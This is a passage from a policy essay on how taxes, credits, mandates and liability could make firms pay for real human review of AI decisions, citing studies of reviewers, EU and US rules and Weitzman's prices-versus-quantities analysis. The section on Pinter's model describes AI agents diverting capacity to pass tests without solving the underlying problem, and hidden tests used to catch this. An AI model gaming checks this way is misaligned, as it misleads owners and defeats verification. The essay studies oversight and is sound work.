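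Planted mistakes are more promising. Yin and colleagues suggest that employers use them to set reviewers' pay, and a tax authority could use them to set the charge. Suppose inspectors plant known mistakes in the insurer's files and charge it $0.74 per claim, multiplied by the share of those mistakes that its reviewers miss. With no review, the insurer owes $0.74 per claim. With real review it owes about $0.30, and the $0.44 saving just makes up the shortfall. With nominal review it owes $0.70, and the $0.04 saving doesn't cover the reviewer's $0.30 cost.

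A charge of $1.40 instead of $0.74 would equal the harm that customers bear, which would make it a Pigouvian tax. It would be hard to administer, because inspectors would need access to live files and reviewers would learn to recognize carelessly made fakes. Software would also pass the test as easily as a person unless the law excluded it, so the government would have to decide whether it wanted fewer mistakes or a person with the power to correct them.

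### A tax credit for reviewers' pay

A 55 percent credit reduces the cost of the real reviewer from $0.80 to $0.36, the same amount she saves the insurer. A slightly larger credit would lead the insurer to hire her. The nominal reviewer still costs about $0.14 after the credit and saves only $0.03, so the insurer would not hire her. The credit is harder to exploit in this way because the insurer always pays part of the wage. Nominal review would become profitable only if the credit passed 90 percent.

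The credit depends on a definition of "reviewer" that firms could exploit. The insurer could claim $38,500 for an employee who answers the telephone and costs $70,000 a year by changing her title to "AI oversight specialist". To prevent this, tax inspectors would have to know how she spent her day. The credit would also go to firms that already check their AI carefully, such as a hospital that bears most of the cost of its AI's errors, without increasing their oversight.

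Even if the subsidized reviewers really checked claims, the insurer would prefer to have them look for overpayments, since it bears the whole loss from those. Customers whose claims were wrongly refused would benefit little unless the law limited the credit to people who review refusals.

The best use of a token tax for oversight might be to help pay for the credit. But a 10 percent tax raises $0.05 on the typical claim, while the credit costs $0.44 per reviewed claim, so the tax would fund the credit for about one claim in nine. Reviewing that ninth could still do a lot of good if the insurer could tell which claims were riskiest.

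### Displacement taxes

A displacement tax might give an insurer a reason to keep some of its clerks as reviewers. A real reviewer who works 1,750 hours a year and spends 72 seconds on each claim gets through 87,500 claims. She costs the insurer $70,000 and saves it $31,500, for a net cost of $38,500. If the insurer owed $38,500 a year for every job it moved to AI, and could avoid the tax by keeping the employee in another role, keeping her as a reviewer would just break even.

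The insurer would have no reason to rush her through the files, because the tax depends on whether it employs her, not on how many claims she signs. But the tax would be the same if she did other work, so if she could bring in $40,000 a year selling policies, the insurer would put her in sales and nobody would check the AI.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, derive the tax described earlier, which makes each firm account for the sales its competitors lose when it lays off workers. The tax would be the same whether or not anyone oversaw the AI, because in their model an automated task always produces the same output as one done by a person. They suggest spending the revenue on retraining. Some of that money could train reviewers, but firms would still need a reason to hire them.

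### When a charge on AI capacity helps

So far, the insurer's actions have not affected wages or the prices other firms face. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements paper, models an economy in which these effects matter.

Firms in the model buy computing capacity and give it to AI agents. Each agent pursues the firm's profit but also a score that has no value to the owner, such as passing a test without solving the problem behind it. It divides its capacity between useful work and raising the score. The more capacity agents across the economy divert to the score, the more likely it is that a shared loss destroys part of everyone's income. Each firm takes the probability of that loss as given.

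Market prices restrain the agents to some extent. When agents divert capacity, employees have less useful AI work to build on, so firms want fewer employees and wages fall. Cheaper labor makes the remaining useful AI work more profitable, which draws some capacity back to it. But if all firms install more capacity, wages rise, agents divert more, and the shared loss becomes more likely. No single firm takes these effects into account, so when there is only one industry, firms buy too much AI. In Pinter's numerical example, the best amount of AI is 14 percent less than firms choose.

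With two industries, firms in one of them may buy too little AI. Suppose one industry makes software, the other makes devices, and buyers need both. If the device industry uses more AI, it makes more devices, so software becomes relatively scarce and its price rises. Useful work then becomes more rewarding for the software industry's agents, and they divert less. In the example, those agents divert 61 percent of their capacity, while the device industry's agents divert only 0.25 percent. Adding AI capacity in the device industry therefore causes little diversion there and prevents more in software.

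A charge on AI capacity can therefore increase or reduce oversight, depending on the industry. The table gives the effect per unit of a small charge, so the signs and relative sizes of the effects matter more than the exact numbers.

| Where the charge applies | Change in total diverted capacity | Change in welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Software | −0.279 | +0.029 |
| Devices | +0.024 | −0.007 |
| Both | −0.256 | +0.022 |

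A small charge on both industries raised welfare in all 27 variants that Pinter tried, but the gain was tiny. A charge equal to a tenth of the average cost of installing another unit of capacity produced a gain worth 0.047 percent of consumption. The case for sparing the device industry also depends on buyers needing both products. If they could easily replace software with devices, cutting capacity slightly in any industry whose agents divert some of it would raise welfare. Pinter notes that setting separate rates would require precise measurements.

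The charge works only by changing how much capacity firms install. Firms pay it at installation, so it doesn't directly affect how an agent later uses that capacity, just as a token tax doesn't affect whether the insurer hires a reviewer.

In Pinter's model, owners can also pay for verification, such as hidden tests that keep an agent from earning credit for code that only looks right. More verification doesn't necessarily help. When every firm verifies more, useful output grows and wages rise, which makes useful AI work less profitable, so owners shift some capacity back to raising the score. Each owner ignores this effect and overestimates the benefit of verification, so firms would verify slightly too much if there were no shared loss. But verification also makes that loss less likely, so overall firms could verify too much or too little.

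Moving a little spending from AI capacity to verification does help. Useful output doesn't fall, because better control makes up for the smaller capacity. Agents also divert less, and the shared loss becomes less likely. This result holds for small shifts away from what firms choose on their own, as long as rising risk doesn't feed on itself too strongly.

Pinter doesn't show that a government should tax AI capacity and spend the money on checking. In the model, the government returns the revenue from the charge to households. A subsidy for verification would need its own calculation, because firms might respond to it differently. Verification in the model also means tests, not a person who can overrule the AI. And nobody in the model is like a customer whose claim is wrongly refused, who bears a loss that the insurer barely notices. Changes in wages would do little to make the insurer take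 that loss into account.

### Entry-level jobs as training for reviewers

There is a stronger case that a displacement tax helps oversight in the long run. Junior employees learn to recognize bad decisions by doing routine work, which AI takes over first. Catalini and colleagues call the result the Missing Junior Loop, in which automating junior work today leaves fewer people able to verify AI later. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) adds that a smaller pool of experts would raise the cost of checking each item. In the travel insurance example, if scarcity raised the cost of a real reviewer from $0.80 to $1.25 per claim, she would cost more than the $1.20 of harm she prevents, and review would no longer be worth buying even for an insurer that bore all the harm.

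Firms have too little reason to prevent this, since a trainee can take her skills to a competitor. Ide (2025) explains in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* why trainees can't solve the problem either. They would gladly pay to work beside a top expert, but they have no savings and can't borrow against skills that a lender can't seize. They can only offer cheap labor, and their wage can't go below zero. When a machine does the routine work better than they do, that offer loses its value, and the best experts take on fewer trainees than would be good for the economy.

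#### Are the junior jobs disappearing?

The most detailed evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses the payroll records of several million American employees to compare occupations by how much of their work AI can do. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, up from 15 percent lower in July 2025. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers.

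AI may explain only part of this. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues allow for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrinks from 18 to 9 percentage points. With further controls the gap is 8 points, an estimate too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT. But allowing for education may hide part of AI's effect, since AI is especially good at what graduates learn from books.

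Other research is also divided on whether AI is reducing junior employment. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) contrasts two findings. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger find that junior employment falls relative to senior employment at firms that adopt AI, while Iscenko and Millet find that job postings for juniors and seniors in exposed occupations have fallen in parallel since spring 2022. According to *The Capability Transfer* (2026), the European Central Bank and the OECD attribute most of the weakness in youth employment to the business cycle and a skills mismatch. South Korea's IT sector advertised 43 percent fewer jobs in 2024 than in 2023, and only 4.4 percent of the postings were for beginners, but *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026) warns that it is hard to show that AI is the cause.

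The gap has kept widening since interest rates peaked, and it is concentrated where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them. So AI probably caused some of the decline, though nobody can yet say how much.

#### What a tax could save

Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the gap comes from reduced hiring. Young workers in exposed occupations have not left or lost their jobs at a higher rate than others. A tax on layoffs would therefore have missed most of the change.

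A tax on each automated task would reach firms that simply stop hiring, but it would have to be very high. A typical travel claim costs the insurer $1.10 with AI, including its share of the harm, and $3 with a clerk. Saving the clerk's work would take a tax of $1.90 per claim, nearly four times the price of the tokens. A modest tax could save only the jobs where AI is slightly cheaper, and these may be the jobs least at risk. In the survey experiment of *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), managers were 0.54 points less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI instead of hiring a junior when the work called for judgment.

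A tax that protects junior jobs may not protect the training they provide. In Ide's model, every trainee still has a job after automation, but the best experts hire fewer of them. The rest learn from weaker mentors and later pass on weaker skills. With the values Ide uses as an illustration, automation raises output by 68 percent at first, but output then grows by only 10 percent per ten-year period instead of 30. After about three decades, the economy produces slightly less than it would have without the automation. A tax that only kept the number of junior jobs constant would not prevent this decline in training. The outcome could be better than in Ide's illustration if AI saved experts enough time to take on more trainees.

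Firms could instead build junior jobs around checking AI. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) describes such a career in call centers, where a beginner might start by handling calls and move up to handling difficult cases, evaluating quality, designing the AI's conversations and finally supervising operations. It leaves open whether firms will invest in this or just hire fewer juniors. Trainees might also get too little practice, a problem *The Institutional Window* warns about. At an error rate of 2 percent, they would see only one mistake in every fifty files.

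Paying for practice looks cheaper than taxing automation. Catalini and colleagues want governments to widen access to simulated practice, in which AI generates cases for people to learn on. Real cases would work too. Suppose the insurer had trainees settle one claim in ten before seeing the AI's answer, with an experienced examiner reviewing their work, and left the rest to the AI. The trainees' claims would cost $3 each instead of $1.10, adding an average of $0.19 per claim across all claims, plus the examiner's time. A government grant could cover that.

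## Rules that require a human, and what human reviewers achieve

Instead of paying firms to check their AI, a government can pass an oversight mandate, a law that requires people to oversee certain automated decisions. The European Union has written such rules, and American states are passing their own, mostly in health care. A reviewer could satisfy many of these rules by signing without reading. In experiments, people who do read often miss the AI's mistakes or overrule it when it is right. Review can improve decisions when firms test their reviewers and send them the riskiest cases, but few mandates require either.

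### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that score people's credit or screen job applicants. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the company that builds such a system must enable the people overseeing it to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
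- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely.

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the firm that uses the system has a separate duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces, the Act requires at least two qualified people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border control.

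Neither article sets a minimum time per decision or a share of errors the overseer must catch. An examiner can understand automation bias and still approve 130 files an hour if that is her target. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses on the companies that build AI and does too little about design and working context, which also cause over-reliance.

The Act also leaves out many decisions. Its list of high-risk uses includes the pricing of life and health insurance but not the settlement of home or travel claims, so Article 14 probably wouldn't apply to the insurer in the earlier examples. A firm can't get its system off the list by adding a reviewer. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, as summarized by the law firm Arthur Cox, human oversight is a condition for using a high-risk system and doesn't affect whether the system counts as high-risk.

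None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. A system already in use before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A bank that starts using a credit-scoring system in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without the oversight that the Act would require of a bank starting in January 2028.

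Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already bars decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person can generally ask for a human to review the decision. An insurer that refuses to pay for a burst pipe can therefore either give an examiner real influence over refusals, or try to rely on an exception and offer review to customers who ask. If 500 customers suffer a serious mistake and 50 of them object, the second option leaves 450 mistakes uncorrected, however good the review is.

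Courts have found automated decision-making even where people formally reviewed or made the final decision. When Uber drivers challenged dismissals based on its software, the company said its staff had reviewed the decisions, and a lower court accepted this. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found the reviews to be little more than "a purely symbolic act", according to Fountain Court Chambers (2023), whose barrister Jacob Turner advised the drivers' lawyer. The decisions therefore counted as solely automated, and the drivers had a right to an explanation. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score from the German agency SCHUFA is itself an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it, even though the lender formally decides.

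The Commission has since proposed loosening Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups that opposes the proposal, explains that the ban would become a conditional permission. A firm could also call an automated decision necessary for a contract even when a person could have made the same decision.

### When a signature is enough

American rules vary more. Khan (2026), in *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age*, sorts state and federal measures by how much human involvement they require, from review of any kind to tasks that AI may not do. The last column of the table covers whether a reviewer could satisfy the wording by approving the AI's decision within seconds. A judge might require more, as the one in Amsterdam did.

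| Measure | What it requires | Would a quick signature do? |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia law on criminal justice | "Human involvement" in critical decisions | Probably |
| Washington law on health benefits | A physician reviews any algorithmic decision to deny a benefit | Possibly, if a physician signs |
| Federal bill on health care | Workers may override the AI in a patient's interest | Yes, because nobody has to check |
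| California bill on employment | The reviewer gathers independent evidence about the worker | No |
| Texas law on health benefits | No use of algorithms to deny benefits | No, because a person has to decide |

In health insurance, a required human review can amount to little more than a signature. Many states already required a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer refused it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had used software to refuse more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine procedures.

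Some wording rewards superficial review. Khan describes bills under which a business no longer has to disclose that it used AI to write a health care document if a person reviews it. A patient might then not be told that AI wrote the document, even if the reviewer only glanced at it.

Rules like the one in Texas avoid this problem by keeping the decision with people. An Illinois bill would similarly reserve nursing assessments, care plans and discharge decisions for nurses. Such rules, like Gates's plan to reserve some jobs for people, leave no AI decision to oversee. They also rule out software that might make fewer mistakes than the people it would replace.

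The California employment bill comes closer to real oversight, because a reviewer with her own evidence has some basis for disagreeing with the machine. Another California bill would give workers at critical infrastructure "unimpeded authority" to override an AI model. Khan notes that an earlier version of that bill also banned performance targets that could push workers to accept the model's recommendations. That ban, since removed, may have mattered more than the authority to override, because workers will soon stop overriding the model if doing so makes them fall behind.

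### Whether reviewers improve decisions

Even a conscientious expert may add little to an AI's decisions. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues (2023) had 180 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's estimate of how likely each disease was, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The AI alone was more accurate than about two-thirds of the radiologists. Seeing the clinical history improved the radiologists' accuracy on average, but seeing the AI's estimates did not.

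The AI's estimates helped radiologists when the AI was confident and did harm when it was unsure. Radiologists gave the estimates too little weight relative to their own judgment. They also treated the AI as an independent second opinion, although both opinions came from the same image and could share a mistake. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that unless radiologists overcome these habits, hospitals should give cases to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and only rarely to a radiologist assisted by AI.

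This fits the wider evidence from before today's language models. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The difference was 0.23 standard deviations, which is small but statistically significant. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding people made the results worse when the AI was better.

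AI now outperforms people at many more tasks than it did in 2023, so the second case has probably become more common. That weakens the argument for using a reviewer only to raise average accuracy. It is weaker evidence against using one to catch rare disasters or hear customers' objections, because most of these experiments did not measure either.

Newer studies mostly find the opposite error from the one the radiologists made, which is trusting the AI too much:

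- Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six cases to diagnose with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the advice on three cases contained deliberate mistakes. They scored 73 percent, against 85 percent for the others.
- Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people reasoning puzzles and an AI assistant that the researchers had secretly set to be right or wrong. Compared with people who had no assistant, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 15 points when it was wrong. Paying for correct answers and giving feedback did not remove the effect.
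- The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025), in *The impact of human-AI interaction on discrimination*, had 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with an AI's advice. They followed a discriminatory AI as often as a fair one.

The third result is the most awkward for the AI Act, because one stated aim of Article 14 is to protect fundamental rights. The professionals could reject any recommendation, but that power alone did not protect the applicants.

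Reviewers may also lose the skills they need to review well. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had started using AI to spot growths during some colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4 percent before the clinics introduced AI to 22.4 percent afterward. The clinics did not assign patients at random, so other changes, such as a heavier workload, may explain part of the fall.

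### The case against relying on a reviewer

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies and concluded that people cannot do the checking the policies expect of them, and that the policies do harm by making faulty systems look safe enough to use. Suppose a welfare agency buys software that wrongly flags claimants for fraud. When critics object, the agency can point to the official who has the final say and keep using the software, while the official takes the blame for its mistakes.

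Green would make the agency justify using the algorithm and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the plan before the agency could use the algorithm. This is a stronger safeguard than a signature, but it would be slow for a private firm that changes its AI model every few months. Green's argument is also weaker where a firm would use the software whether or not the law required human review. If an insurer will automate its refusals anyway, even a reviewer who catches a fifth of the mistakes leaves customers better off, provided she does not overturn many correct decisions.

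Legislators often assume that people will make up for whatever machines do badly. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, call this assumption the "MABA-MABA trap", after old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A person and a machine together form a new system with its own ways of failing. The person may be too slow to keep up with the machine, or the machine may leave her with nothing to do until an emergency.

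One of their examples is the American destroyer John S. McCain, which collided with another ship in 2017, killing ten sailors. The captain distrusted the ship's new navigation system and switched it to manual mode, unaware that this removed safeguards and let different stations take over the steering. The on-screen notice showing which station was steering was so small that neither helmsman realized the wrong station had control, and another sailor might well have misread it too. The Navy blamed the captain, and nobody responsible for the technology faced any known consequences.

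Chiodo and colleagues classify such failures by whether they come from the machine, the workflow, the interface, the human or outside pressures such as unreasonable laws. Training the reviewer directly addresses only some of these failures.

Crootof and colleagues also want legislators to state why they require a person. That person may be there to correct errors, to give a decision a human face, to take the blame or, in what they call a "warm body" role, to preserve a job. Professionals who want to keep their jobs have a reason to describe them as error correction. A government that wants fewer errors might do better to require more accurate software, and if it wants to preserve jobs, voters should be able to debate the cost openly.

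### What would make review work

Crootof and colleagues recommend regulating the whole system, and do not conclude that governments should drop human review. American agencies already regulate trains, nuclear reactors and medical devices this way. Rules for automatic train control require designers to build systems that keep the operator involved, warn her in time to act, explain what they have done and make it easy to recover from a mistake. Since the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the nuclear regulator has required certain applicants to design control rooms around what people can see and do under pressure. This kind of regulation is expensive, and it comes from industries where a failure can kill many people.

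Training alone seems to be the weakest remedy. The physicians in Pakistan had all completed 20 hours of instruction on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, but the planted mistakes still misled them.

Giving people the power to overrule an algorithm improves decisions only if they use it well. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied American bail judges who could overrule an algorithm's recommendation. When they did, nine in ten did worse than the algorithm and the rest did better. An insurer with similar examiners would gain by letting only the best of them overturn the AI's decisions, but to identify them it would need a record of how their past decisions had turned out.

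Directing reviewers' time to risky cases has produced the most encouraging result. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with more than 100,000 women, an AI system scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read most of the images and two read the riskiest, whereas in standard screening two read every image. The AI-supported group had 44 percent fewer readings, yet the radiologists found 6.4 cancers per thousand women instead of 5.0. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common, at 1.55 per thousand women against 1.76. The trial did not test whether radiologists catch the AI's mistakes, but it shows that less human time can produce better results if it goes to the right cases. A law requiring the same review of every decision would prevent reviewers from dividing their time this way.

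Planted errors give firms a basis for reviewers' pay, and they may also help reviewers notice real errors, because people tend to miss what they rarely see. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked volunteers to search cluttered images for a tool. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one in a hundred did. In later experiments, short periods of practice with many targets and immediate feedback kept people's performance up when targets became rare again.

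Airports already use this idea. Their scanners insert fake images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, and the screener then learns whether she spotted them. This has not made screening reliable. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover American investigators had carried banned items through checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Some of those failures had nothing to do with X-rays, but good scores on planted images evidently do not guarantee good security.

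Article 14 does not require firms to test their overseers with planted mistakes. A regulator could still ask for the results of such a test as evidence that a system's overseers are effective, and those results would be harder to fake than a training certificate.

### What older staffing mandates achieved

Mandates for AI oversight are too new to show how many people firms will hire because of them or how many errors those people will catch. Older mandates for nurses and train crews give some idea of what happens when a law requires people to be present.

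A 1999 California law limits how many patients a hospital nurse may look after. Since 2005 the limit on general medical and surgical wards has been five, down from six when the rules took effect in 2004. Matthew McHugh and colleagues (2011) found that the law added about half an hour of nursing per patient per day, and that hospitals did not meet the limits by replacing registered nurses with less qualified staff. The extra demand for nurses probably also raised their pay. Barbara Mark and colleagues (2009) found that between 2000 and 2006 nurses' wages in California's cities grew by up to 12 percent more than in cities elsewhere.

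The effect on patients is less certain. Linda Aiken and colleagues (2010) surveyed more than 22,000 nurses in California, New Jersey and Pennsylvania and estimated that if the other two states had matched California's staffing on surgical wards, New Jersey would have had 14 percent fewer surgical deaths and Pennsylvania 11 percent fewer. But hospitals with more nurses may also be better in other ways.

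Andrew Cook and colleagues (2012) avoided part of this problem by comparing Californian hospitals before and after the law. Hospitals that had been below the standard hired more nurses per patient, but the only two outcomes studied, deaths after treatable complications and pressure sores, did not improve relative to other hospitals. In Queensland, Australia, which introduced ratios in 2016, McHugh and colleagues (2021) found that deaths within 30 days fell by about 11 percent at hospitals covered by the ratios but did not fall at comparison hospitals. They estimated that shorter stays and fewer readmissions saved about twice what the extra nurses cost.

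One of the clearest benefits of California's nurse staffing law went to the nurses themselves. Paul Leigh and colleagues (2015) estimated that it reduced their rate of workplace injuries and illnesses by about a third. That is a good reason for a staffing rule, but a separate one from patient safety.

The evidence that a second person improves safety is weaker for train crews. In 2024 the Federal Railroad Administration required at least two crew members on most American trains. Large freight railroads already ran their trains this way under union agreements, so the rule cost them little at first. Its main cost to them is the money they could otherwise save if automation makes a second person unnecessary. The agency had acknowledged in 2016 that it had no reliable data on whether one-person crews were more or less safe, and in 2019 it withdrew an earlier version of the rule. Supporters often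 cite the 2013 disaster in Lac-Mégantic, Canada, where an oil train rolled into the town and killed 47 people after its only operator had parked it and left it unattended. Canadian investigators could not determine whether a second crew member would have prevented the disaster.

Mandates can also outlast their purpose. In the early twentieth century, Arkansas required long freight trains to carry an engineer, a fireman, a conductor and three brakemen. The fireman's main job was to tend a steam engine's fire, but the law still applied after diesel engines had replaced steam. In the 1960s a federal court found that Arkansas's crew laws had no substantial effect on safety. The Supreme Court let them stand in 1968, holding that weighing costs against safety was a job for legislators.

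An inspector can easily count the nurses on a ward or the people in a locomotive cab. A government could write a similar rule limiting the travel insurer to 400 claims per reviewer in an eight-hour day. But a reviewer at her desk may not check any claims, whereas a nurse on a ward usually does some nursing. Unless legislators changed the limit, it would also cost the insurer as much per claim when the AI erred once in a thousand claims as when it erred once in fifty.

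## Choosing between taxes, mandates and liability

A government that wants an insurer to review more of its AI's decisions can put a price on review, through a tax credit or a charge, or order the insurer to review a minimum share. If the government knew exactly what review cost and how much harm it prevented, both methods would work equally well, because some price would lead the insurer to review the share the government wanted. The economist Martin Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), worked out which does better when the government is uncertain about those costs and benefits. A government can also make firms pay for their AI's mistakes, which doesn't require counting reviewed decisions.

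### A price or a minimum share

Under a price, the insurer reviews less than the government expected if review turns out to be expensive, and more if it turns out to be cheap. Under a mandate, it reviews the same share either way. Weitzman's formula gives the average gain from choosing a price:

advantage of a price = variance × (B″ + C″) ÷ (2 × C″²)

The variance measures how far off the government's estimate of the cost of extra review tends to be. C″ is the rate at which extra review gets more expensive as the share grows. B″ is the rate at which its usefulness changes, which is negative because sensible reviewers start with the riskiest files. A positive result favors a price and a negative one favors a mandate.

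Suppose the insurer expands review in steps of ten percentage points, each costing $40,000 more than the one before, and the government's estimate of the cost of a step is typically off by $10,000. In units of $10,000, the variance is 1 and C″ is 4. When a step costs $10,000 more than expected, an insurer facing a price reviews 2.5 percentage points less. Such adjustments save an average of $1,250 in costs, but they also move the insurer away from the share the government was aiming for. If each step is worth $10,000 less than the one before (B″ = −1), the average loss from missing that share is about $310, so the price is better by about $940, or +0.09 in the formula. If each step is worth $80,000 less (B″ = −8), the average loss is $2,500 and the mandate is better by $1,250, or −0.125.

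Travel claims resemble the first case. A wrongly refused claim does about the same harm however many others the insurer has checked, so the benefit of extra review falls slowly. A power grid where AI agents issue the switching commands resembles the second case. Engineers can handle a few bad commands, but slightly more at once could black out a region, so the government would want to set the level of review directly.

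The choice also depends on how quickly the cost of review rises. If an insurer can hire any number of reviewers at the same cost per file, C″ is close to zero, and a credit set slightly too low leads to no review, while one set slightly too high leads to review of every file. The credit for travel claims worked this way, with a threshold at 55 percent. If reviewers are scarce, as radiologists are, the cost per file rises steeply and both policies lead to nearly the same share of files being reviewed. Weitzman concluded that setting a price can go disastrously wrong in more situations than setting a quantity can.

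The formula also assumes that surprises about the cost of review are uncorrelated with surprises about its benefit. For AI they often go together, because an unfamiliar kind of claim takes longer to check and the AI is more likely to get it wrong. An insurer facing a price would then cut back on review when it mattered most. In the example that favored a price, the mandate becomes better once the correlation exceeds 0.375, if the government is equally unsure about cost and benefit.

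A single price leads firms with cheaper review to do more of it, and Weitzman found that this advantage of prices grows with the number of independent firms. But it requires one firm's output to substitute for another's. Careful AI review at one hospital doesn't help patients at another, so for most AI decisions, the relevant comparison between prices and mandates is the one for a single firm.

The government may also not know whose reviews do the most good. Kang (2026), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, looks for the policy with the best worst-case result. A uniform subsidy is best if the people or firms keenest to respond are also those whose response helps others most. If the government doesn't know whether that is true, the safest policy is a minimum quantity, or sometimes no intervention. AI review may well need a minimum, because among firms whose mistakes do similar damage, those that pay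 for most of the damage are keenest to check, and their extra checking helps others least. The pattern would reverse if the keenest firms were mainly those whose mistakes did the most damage.

#### Seeing the quality of review

Weitzman's comparison assumes that the government can observe what it pays for or orders. In a footnote, he warns that prices may be at a great disadvantage when inspectors can run only a pass-or-fail test. His example is an open-pit mine, where nobody can measure the pollution seeping into the ground but an inspector can easily see whether the required equipment is installed.

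AI review is like the mine, because an inspector can count approvals but can't see how carefully the reviewer read the files. Faivre and Cen think taxes have the advantage of working through measurable activities without technical rules. For oversight this is a weakness, because the activity that is easy to measure is the wrong one to target. A mandate to review 30 percent of decisions has the same problem. A mandate to test reviewers with planted mistakes is closer to requiring the mine's equipment.

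### Making someone pay for the mistakes

Liability doesn't require measuring review, because it is based on the harm. A reviewer who approves everything saves a liable firm almost nothing, so the firm has little reason to hire her. But liability works only if someone notices a mistake, proves it and sues, and if the law specifies who pays.

De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, model a professional, such as a doctor, who asks an AI whether to take a risky step and can make the effort to check the answer. The AI's developer can pay to make it more accurate, but buyers can't see how much it has spent. If the doctor is liable, she checks whenever the benefit to society justifies the effort, but the developer gains nothing from improving accuracy, so it doesn't invest. If the developer is liable, it invests, but the doctor has less reason to check. Making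 the user liable can therefore be the better rule only if it leads her to check.

With De Chiara and colleagues' illustrative values, a fully liable doctor checks the AI's go-ahead only if the AI is right between about 57 and 95 percent of the time. Below that range she avoids the risky step, and above it checking isn't worth the effort. Above about 83 percent, developer liability gives a better overall result, even though it ends checking entirely. Other values would move these thresholds, but developer liability always gives the better result once the AI is accurate enough, so human oversight is only a temporary need in this model.

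A compromise is to hold the doctor liable unless she checked, and the developer liable if she did. De Chiara and colleagues find that this leads to too much checking, some of it done only to shift liability to the developer. When the risky step is worth taking even without the AI's advice, the temptation to check for this reason is strongest for people who are bad at spotting mistakes, because they rarely find anything that would leave them responsible. The rule therefore rewards nominal review, and courts must establish whether the doctor really checked. The law could also split the damages between doctor and developer, but each would then have less reason to do their part.

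Contracts already shift liability toward the firms that use AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) reports that OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the previous twelve months' fees, except for intellectual property claims. By De Chiara and colleagues' reasoning, this limit gives users a reason to check the AI's output but gives the developer little reason to improve accuracy that buyers can't see.

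The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in February 2025. Lawmakers disagree about reviving it, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt new product liability rules. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that these rules make a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand liable for harm to people, even if the company was not at fault, but not for lost money. A patient injured by an agent could claim under them, but a customer whose insurer wrongly refused to cover a burst pipe could not, because the customer lost only money. In the United States, senators from both parties want makers and users of advanced AI to face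 civil and criminal liability, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

### Firms that cannot pay

Liability deters harm only up to what a firm can pay. Suppose a company worth $10 million runs a system with a 1 percent chance of doing $1 billion of harm. The expected harm is $10 million, but the company's expected loss is only $100,000, or 1 percent of that, however strict the law is.

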